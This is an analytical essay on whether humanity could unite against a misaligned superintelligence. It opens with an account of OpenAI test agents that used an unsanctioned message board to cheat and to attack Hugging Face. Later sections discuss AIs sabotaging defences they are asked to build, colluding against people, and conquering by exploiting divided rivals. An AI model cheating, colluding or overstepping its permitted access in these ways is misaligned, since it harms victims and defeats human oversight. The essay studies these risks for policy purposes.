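People got some practice in dealing with AI agents that work together when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks. The software company Elcomsoft notes on its blog that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safety training that makes its models refuse such work. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

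OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives most of the dates. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the break-in on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to Elcomsoft, but didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

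So the AI's own developer took about eight days from the start of the break-in to detect it, and attribution took one more day. For at least four days, the victim knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose. RAND's fictional week of uncertainty therefore looks about right, even though the two companies were not military rivals. Two hostile governments with the same evidence might well have taken longer to attribute the attack.

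A superintelligence would probably be harder to catch than these agents, which were trying to do well in a test. But companies can learn from an incident like this and watch their agents more closely. The eight-day detection time comes from a single case in which people were not expecting an attack.

The official response was piecemeal. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July. In early August, Rep. Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), which points out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports released on 26 August. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that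 "might be the last one we get".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides did not discuss US limits on chip exports. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue at about this time, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

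Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. They signed no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the White House announced on 25 September that the dialogue would continue and the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed this a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

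On 12 November, the United States and China were still developing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). By 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

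This is a rough measure of how long the "agree" step takes in peacetime. The governments agreed to have a channel 66 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and were still working on it after 114 days. They weren't in a hurry, and it isn't clear how much the July incident had to do with the talks. In an emergency, two leaders could call each other, but they would be improvising with someone they distrust.

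A working channel would be close to the back channel that RAND's players wanted. Bessent suggests that each country could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would help if the country knew about the incident. The United States could hardly have sent a warning before 20 July, because until then not even OpenAI had connected its agents with the break-in.

The other side would also have to believe the warning. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack would also say, "It wasn't us, it was an AI we lost control of." To be convincing, a government telling the truth might have to hand over logs, let foreign experts examine the model, or shut down some of its own valuable data centres. Officials would find this much easier if they had agreed in advance what evidence to share, but that evidence could reveal a great deal about a country's most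 advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could make an accidental war less likely during an AI crisis, but it doesn't commit either government to help the other against an AI that has escaped from a company.

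The rivalry continued that week, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this competition and the military agreement. There may be none in ordinary times, but RAND's players thought there would be one in a crisis.

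By the end of November 2026, the two governments had made a start on sharing information. They had announced no common command, no joint plan for shutting down data centres, and no promise to refuse separate deals with an AI. If a dangerous system had appeared that month, they would have had to work out almost everything before its advantage became decisive.

### Would unity have to come before the AI exists?

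Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a worldwide halt, don't expect people to act together in time to defeat a superintelligence. They think people can only avoid the contest, which takes unity because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Vermeer also stresses prevention, but on the weaker claim that nobody has yet found a reliable way to fight back.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would recruit as many other countries as possible by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and would put pressure on those that refused.

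How long a pause could last depends on how many countries take part. By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, without making other countries comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, a halt lasting decades would have to cover everyone.

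The agreement's main rule would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use existing models.

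To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would follow new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to check how the chips were being used. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other.

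A limit on computation alone would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, then after four years a legal training run could match what originally took a run 81 times as large, or about 20 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses of AI would remain legal.

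If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. It might then use other means to disrupt the project. The members would lift the halt only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, although they expect uncontrolled development to concentrate power even more. They accept that a country might run a secret project despite the agreement, and that no one can predict how well the safeguards would work.

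The technical plan's proponents think it would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that it could become inadequate as AI improved. Once an AI that could automate AI research existed, banning new training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models. A new method that needed far less computation could let dangerous projects run on ordinary computers, which inspectors might be unable to monitor.

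The largest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that this had not changed by November 2026. Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. The incident channel could be one of these, though it falls far short of a ban on training.

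Even if the agreement failed to prevent a superintelligence, its records and inspectors would help governments detect it and act sooner. A secret project could still remove much of this benefit, because inspectors wouldn't be monitoring an unlisted data centre.

The agreement also leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that openly broke it might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and the others would have plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. They are optimistic that good monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, but the other governments might have only months to detect a breach, agree on a response and act.

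## Which defences work only if everyone takes part?

A worldwide halt to AI development can fail if one country secretly breaks it, but a vaccine can protect everyone even if only one laboratory invents it. So how much harm disunity does depends partly on which defences people rely on.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link defences, which are only as good as the effort of the least careful participant, from best-shot defences, which protect everyone once any one participant produces them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with city walls. If n builders each put up one stretch of a single wall, to heights x₁ to xₙ, attackers will climb the lowest stretch, so the protection is min(x₁, …, xₙ). If each builder instead puts a separate wall around the whole city, only the highest wall matters, so the protection is max(x₁, …, xₙ).

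Suppose an AI needs one unguarded country to hide in, and each of 20 countries has a 95 percent chance of keeping it out. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If each country's chance is 99 percent, the chance that all 20 succeed rises to about 82 percent. If people instead need only one of the 20 countries to invent something, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

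If one of the 20 countries refuses to guard against the AI, the chance of keeping it out falls to zero, however careful the other 19 are. If one refuses to work on the invention, the chance of success falls only from 88 to 86 percent.

Adding participants weakens a defence that fails if any one of them lets the AI in. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of keeping the AI out, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only 14 percent. By contrast, having more inventors work on a defence can only help.

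People have less reason to shirk when a defence is only as strong as its weakest part. Someone who builds a low stretch of wall endangers himself along with everyone else, but if the defence depends on an invention, he can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, where only the largest contribution counts. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

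When countries each build a stretch of the same wall, none gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. If three countries would like walls of nine, seven and two metres, all three may stop at two. According to Varian, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is. An AI could make this worse by paying one country to neglect its part, which would be much cheaper than paying all of them.

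Most real defences fall between Hirshleifer's two types. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats those types as the ends of a range, with "weaker link" and "better shot" as intermediate cases. For example, an AI would be less dangerous if it found refuge in a country with few computers than in one with many.

### When the attacker can choose

The calculations above assume that each country's chance of holding is independent of what happens in the others. This might be reasonable for storms or accidents, but an intelligent attacker can choose where to attack and learn from its failures. If it concentrated on one of the 20 countries and cut that country's chance of holding from 95 to 50 percent, the chance that all 20 held would fall from 36 to 19 percent.

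The countries' defences are also not independent if they rely on the same thing. Suppose all 20 use the same security software, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Then they all hold or all fail together, and the chance that all hold is 95 percent instead of 36 percent. Sharing good software therefore helps a weakest-link defence, although a flaw would leave every country exposed at once.

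Sharing an AI is more dangerous for a best-shot defence. If all 20 countries ask the same AI to invent what they need, they may have little more than one chance, and their probability of success could fall from 88 percent towards 10 percent. If that AI is the enemy, the probability could be lower still.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007), an economics paper, models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender gains nothing from the contest, even with an advantage at each one. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without a fight.

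Varian gives a more hopeful result for a single front. The attacker gives up if defending takes less effort, relative to what the defender could lose, than attacking does relative to what the attacker could gain. The defender then does just enough to keep the attacker away. People would have everything to lose, which favours them, but an AI that can run many copies of itself might be able to attack with very little effort.

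### Which real defences are weakest-link?

Disease detection can be either type. UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) treats it as weakest-link, because an outbreak may begin in the country least able to notice it. That is right if the aim is to stop a disease where it starts. But if an AI released a disease in a dozen cities, any one could raise the alarm. If each had a 30 percent chance of noticing in time, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one did, again assuming the chances are independent.

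The city would then have to tell the others, and governments sometimes punish those who do. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and several rich countries responded by banning flights from there. World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In November 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

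The science behind vaccines is a best-shot problem, meaning that one successful effort is enough. UNDP points out that researchers had been publishing relevant findings for two decades before Covid-19, and that others published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, nine months after WHO declared a pandemic. Countries didn't have to cooperate much to achieve this, and they then shared the vaccines very unequally. Eradicating a disease is much harder, because everyone has to succeed. Polio has outlasted several eradication deadlines, partly because one strain persists in a few small areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan.

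Filtering indoor air protects people almost as well when countries don't cooperate. A country that filters the air in its buildings protects its own people whatever its neighbours do, and makes its neighbours slightly safer because it passes on fewer infections.

Screening of DNA orders is close to a pure weakest-link defence. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and whether an order contains parts of something dangerous, but a customer turned away by one company can try another. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that on 5 November 2026 the United States made screening mandatory for suppliers to federally funded researchers, to take effect in stages over 340 days. Before that it was voluntary. NTI calls on Congress to cover other buyers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

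Other countries might adopt screening without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that foreign companies might screen their orders so that they can sell to the large American market. That incentive would be weaker for companies that don't want American customers, and an attacker would look for those companies.

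People may be able to strengthen a weakest-link defence by hiding the weak link. The goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) include getting more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders, getting 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and keeping enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers are careless. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. A criminal who picks a supplier at random gets caught 72 percent of the time, while one who knows a supplier that doesn't screen is never caught. Secrecy would help less against a superintelligence, which might work out from public clues which suppliers were careless.

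Secure software is partly best-shot, since one team can write a program without serious flaws and everyone can copy it. Each organisation still has to install it, though. A hospital that does is safer even if the hospital next door doesn't, but if the two share a network, an intruder may get into both through the unprotected one.

Oversight of large computing sites is mostly a weakest-link defence, because a dangerous project can move to wherever nobody is watching. It doesn't require identical laws, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries can regulate AI differently if they pay attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. As with chip tracking, oversight could also still work if governments missed a few small sites.

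### Buterin's case for spreading defences through society

If enough defences work without everyone taking part, people might be able to resist a superintelligence without being very united. The best-known case for this is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers much of the world with factories. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then kills most people within hours.

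Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, and doesn't dispute here that it could be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

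He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected, so that they can isolate, could cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Multiplying these gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

and he suggests a total reduction of perhaps 10 to 20 times. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would just be enough. A tenfold reduction would leave each patient infecting up to 1.8 others, and measles would keep spreading. An AI might also choose something that spreads more easily than measles.

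The estimate depends on nearly everyone having the defences. If half of all infections would happen in places without them, spread would fall to 0.5 + 0.5/18, or about 53 percent of its original level, which is less than a twofold reduction. If only a tenth would happen there, the reduction would be almost sevenfold. So these defences can work in one country without every other country taking part, provided most people in that country have them.

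Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't promise that people would win cleanly. This seems right for an AI that can safely wait, but less so for one that expects people to shut it down soon.

He argues that defenders will eventually have the advantage in hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder could break into almost anything. But if software developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before they release a program, leaving none for the attacker to find. He expects bugs to remain in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than fix them, and in cases where nobody can say exactly what a program should do. But he thinks developers could eliminate the bugs that would let an intruder take control of the systems keeping people alive.

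Part of his evidence is a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an AI-generated survey and covers code written with the best security techniques, not the software most people use. His stronger argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, can't write secure code, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

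To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst that is only slightly less capable. Giving everyone such an assistant would take a long time, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key company employees. He would also like people to get their information from many sources, so that no AI could control all of it.

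Buterin argues that these defences work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack all of their defences at once, and people still want to defend themselves. None of these conditions requires a worldwide agreement, and he warns against relying on a single dominant power.

### Who would build the defences?

The first superintelligence might itself build the filters, software and assistants. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski points out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. If a defensive technology threatened their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a bad version. Demski doubts that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If twenty AI advisers share the same fault,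 consulting all of them doesn't provide twenty independent chances of getting honest advice.

Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to the loyal assistants. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The leading AI companies also absorb or defeat their rivals, so nobody else is developing the defences. He agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, but thinks people would still face "the superior player", which would also be in a stronger position.

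Demski also expects a superintelligence to attack in a way that people can't foresee. Defences against disease, hacking and persuasion would then miss the method it chose. This is a weakness in any argument built by answering attacks one at a time.

Kokotajlo adds that surviving an attack is different from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. The forecaster Lukas Finnveden replies that Buterin's local authorities are meant to prevent one AI from controlling such an army, but he doubts that AI police forces could match a national AI military.

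Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubts that people build defences early enough. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He also complains that governments didn't stop risky virus research even after Covid-19. These are only two examples, and people do sometimes prepare, as they did with vaccine research before the pandemic. But the examples show that an affordable defence won't necessarily exist when people need it.

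People are more likely to build defences that are also useful in everyday life. Clean air reduces ordinary illness, and secure software stops ordinary thieves. Individuals, companies and local governments can contribute without waiting for a national plan. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries and companies that withstand AI accidents well could gain an advantage over rivals that develop advanced AI sooner. Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents well short of a takeover, but some of the same preparations would also help against a takeover.

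### Could people catch an AI that built them badly?

The researcher Tom Davidson is more hopeful than Kokotajlo that people would notice sabotage. He suggests that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts find a great idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was deliberately holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He admits a company might not bother, and it's unclear how much this would help.

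Kokotajlo answers with an analogy to AI companies today. Outside experts could list ten things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI might be doing none of them. Some people would be alarmed, but others would see only a reasonable difference of opinion. Similarly, an AI could work enthusiastically on many defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and its makers would never agree that this proved anything.

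Finnveden thinks the analogy understates what a company's employees could do if they all insisted on these defences. That would be more like the US government and most of society putting pressure on OpenAI than like a few charities criticising it. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees were suspicious. So these defences depend heavily on unity inside one company, whatever governments do.

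People could also catch an AI if another AI reported it. Finnveden, like Karnofsky, worries that misaligned AIs would join forces against people. Davidson replies that only one of them would have to side with people to expose the rest, and that people could offer it a reward. A conspiracy also depends on every member keeping quiet. If 20 AIs were plotting and each had an independent 5 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform is about 64 percent.

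But AIs with similar training might all make the same choice, which would bring the chance back towards 5 percent. Finnveden also thinks that people might not be able to tell which AI was lying, and that people probably wouldn't offer a large enough reward. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence and that it would betray them once it no longer needed them.

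Ruthenis doesn't think mathematical proof would solve the problem either. In principle, people could use software from an AI they distrusted if it came with a proof that a simple program could check. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the checking program, or to prove something slightly different from what people thought they had asked for. Different teams could each write a checker to reduce the danger from bugs, but this wouldn't help if people had asked for a proof of the wrong thing.

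### Would a defender six months behind lose?

One company might build a trustworthy AI but get there later than its rivals. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, such as a biological one, by preparing carefully. But he fears that a defender six months behind would lose, because the leading AI would think of a strategy the defender had missed or sabotage its preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the takeoff, though he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

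Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because both the defences and the takeover would require years of physical construction. If he is right, just one company making its AI trustworthy would make people much safer. He sees this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

Whether the delay matters depends on how long each side needs. Suppose the attacker needs 36 months to build its factories and robots, while the defender needs 24 months to install sensors and filters. If the defender starts six months late, it still finishes six months before the attacker. If the attacker needs only 12 months, the defender loses even if both start together. A six-month delay changes the result only if the attacker's project takes longer than the defender's, but by less than six months.

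This supports Davidson if a takeover requires years of construction. It helps less against persuasion or hacking, which may require very little equipment, and a six-month lead in ideas could be enormous during a fast takeoff. Davidson's argument also assumes that people let the trustworthy AI do the building. If governments spent a year arguing about which company to believe, a trustworthy AI six months behind would in effect be 18 months behind.

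### Do physics and mathematics protect people?

A defence that no amount of intelligence could break would work without a trustworthy AI. In the RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater set out the hypothesis that people can build safeguards on limits that bind even a superintelligence. These limits come from the difficulty of some computations, from information theory (the mathematics of what messages can reveal), and from the need to act in the physical world. The safeguards are meant to stop an AI some of the time, slow it down, and make people more likely to notice it.

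Cleverness has limits. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers. Researchers have worked out how to play it perfectly, so no superintelligence could play it better.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, sending a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. They add more protection as AIvan becomes more capable, and finally encrypt the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every possible message of that length then fits what AIvan intercepts equally well, so AIvan can't work out which one Alice sent, however much it thinks.

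AIvan could still steal the key or persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is uncertain and may expose the AI, and that requiring several people to approve an action would make persuasion harder. If AIvan needed to persuade five people and had a 50 percent chance with each, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time. This is a best-shot defence, since a single refusal is enough. But if the chance with each person were 90 percent, AIvan would succeed 59 percent of the time, and an argument that worked on one person might work on the others too.

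Defenders also face mathematical limits. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that strict containment is impossible in principle, because it would require simulating a program that can run any other program, on input as complex as the state of the world. This rules out a general method that guarantees safety in every case, but barriers could still be useful, just as a prison can hold most prisoners without predicting everything they might do.

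The RAND hypothesis has larger problems in practice. People have already defeated many safeguards that sounded reliable. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. A superintelligence would presumably be at least as resourceful as the people who made it. A physical limit may also be too high to help. Nothing can travel faster than light, but a bullet can kill at a far lower speed.

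Alice and Bob also have only one message to protect. A real society has weapons, power stations, water supplies, vehicles and millions of people who operate them, so it would again have to defend many fronts, and an AI might not have to win on all of them. If it could kill one person in a hundred, it might frighten the rest into submission. Engineers would need years to find and protect the most dangerous systems, and would have to keep testing them as AI improved, so a fast takeoff could outpace them.

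Still, this kind of protection would work against a dangerous AI no matter who built it, unlike making one company's AI trustworthy. That makes it worth testing, particularly for the systems that could do the most harm, even if it can't protect everything.

### Unity, time or a trustworthy AI?

The table gives rough judgements of how much each defence depends on agreement between countries, on years of preparation, and on having an advanced AI that people can trust.

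| Defence | Unity between countries | Time to prepare | A trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Medium, mainly to share warnings | High | Low |
| Clean indoor air | Low | High | Low |
| Vaccines | Low to invent, higher to distribute | High | Medium |
| Screening of DNA orders | High | Medium | Low |
| Secure software | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Oversight of large computing sites | High | Medium | Low |
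| Assistants that resist persuasion | Low | Medium | High |
| Safeguards based on physical limits | Low | High | Low |

The ratings for trust assume that people use existing methods. If they rely on a superintelligence to design new air filters or vaccines much faster, they need less time but have to trust it more. Demski's objection is therefore strongest in a fast takeoff, when people would have little choice but to let the AI design the defences.

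Unity matters more than the table suggests, because if governments together slowed AI development by several years, people would have time to install filters and test safeguards that require no further cooperation. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware partly for this reason.

But more time doesn't help every defence. Suppose three laboratories each have a 10 percent chance per year of making a vital invention. The chance that at least one has succeeded is 27 percent after one year and 85 percent after six. Now suppose 20 countries each have a 99 percent chance per year of keeping a dangerous AI project out. The chance that all 20 succeed is 82 percent over one year but only 30 percent over six. If governments use oversight of computing sites to gain time, they have to finish the other defences before one of them fails to maintain that oversight.

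## Did division decide the conquests in which small forces beat large societies?

Small groups with better weapons have attacked much larger societies many times. If the societies that fell lost mainly because they were divided, that would be some evidence that unity helps against a stronger opponent. In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo uses three such conquests to argue that a fairly modest AI might take over the world. He warns that he isn't a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

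### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. On the way he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. After the victory the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region.

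When Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised to come in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and took him hostage. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him, and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in a campaign that had largely succeeded by 1513. His enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, but he won crucial allies by taking sides in local conflicts.

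Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology and were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that the equipment alone would have been enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given it to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. This is only a guess, and those warriors would also have had no ships bringing them more equipment.

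A small force can decide a war between two large ones. Suppose each native side at Tenochtitlan had 80,000 warriors, the Spaniards numbered 1,000, and the stronger side always won. With their allies, the Spaniards would win if they added any strength at all. If the allies had stayed at home, each Spaniard would have had to be worth more than 80 native warriors, and if the allies had joined the Aztecs, more than 160. After winning, the Spaniards could turn on their allies, who had also lost many warriors and no longer had a rival empire to ask for help.

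The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo suggests. He thinks they had few failures, and so denies that he picked unusual cases. One of the eight recent books reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes how Pedro de Alvarado tried to take the northern Inca empire in 1534, made a disastrous crossing of the snowy Andes, and found that other Spaniards had got there first. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Kokotajlo's cases therefore show that such a conquest is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often one would succeed.

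### Whose disunity?

Kokotajlo's post lists handicaps that the conquerors overcame, such as their tiny numbers and their ignorance of the countries they invaded. It also lists their quarrels with one another, under the heading "Being disunited". Albuquerque, for example, took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo infers that AIs might be able to conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other.

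He wonders why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another in the same way. At least one tried something similar. The Spanish had installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he rebelled. He later sheltered some Spaniards from the losing side of their civil war, and they murdered him.

One likely reason is that Spaniards who lost a quarrel with other Spaniards usually stayed on the Spanish side. When Cortés defeated the force that had come to arrest him, he added the survivors to his army. Peoples the Aztecs had defeated also joined him, so he gained soldiers from divisions on both sides. Disunity among AIs would help people little if an AI that lost to its rivals would join them rather than help us.

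### What did the native allies contribute?

*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk 2007) collects research on the native peoples who fought alongside the Spanish. In the opening chapter, Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall count about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 native allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan. This is far below Kokotajlo's figure for the allies. The sources are vague because they often count captains instead of soldiers, and a captain might lead either 200 or 400 men. But by either estimate, the Spaniards made up only about 0.5 to 2 percent of the army that took the city.

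The allies outnumbered the Spaniards five to one even before the war with the Aztecs began. They also served as guides, spies, interpreters, porters and cooks, and the Spaniards could hardly have found their way or fed themselves without them. Some allies conquered places on their own. According to a petition by his grandson, a local lord called Matzatzin accepted a sword and a lance from Cortés and conquered as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell. The grandson wanted a tax exemption, so he had reason to exaggerate, though some thirty witnesses supported him.

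"Allies" may be the wrong word, because it makes the war sound like a Spanish project that local people helped with. Restall has since said that many local leaders recruited the Spaniards. According to Dyck, a book by Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Gallup-Diaz (2010), in *Review of Indian Conquistadors*, notes that some of these peoples painted the conquest much as they had painted their earlier wars, with themselves as the victors.

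The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors and took in the Spaniards after the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo (2021) argues that the Aztec empire could not have collapsed without native allies.

### Would a united Mexico have won?

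The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers if they had fought alone. But she thinks Europeans were bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually. On open ground, a few hundred Spaniards with steel armour, crossbows and horses could hold off huge numbers of enemies. Cortés recorded the first death among his own men only several weeks into the campaign against Tenochtitlan.

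Ships mattered even more than weapons, because they kept bringing men, horses and powder. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. By late April Cortés had about 900 Spanish soldiers, more than he had landed with, although the Aztecs had killed between 400 and 600 the previous summer.

Both of Townsend's claims can be true. A united Mexico would very probably have destroyed the expedition of 1519, but other expeditions would have followed. Unity would then have given local people more time, perhaps enough to learn to use horses and steel, or perhaps only a few more years of independence.

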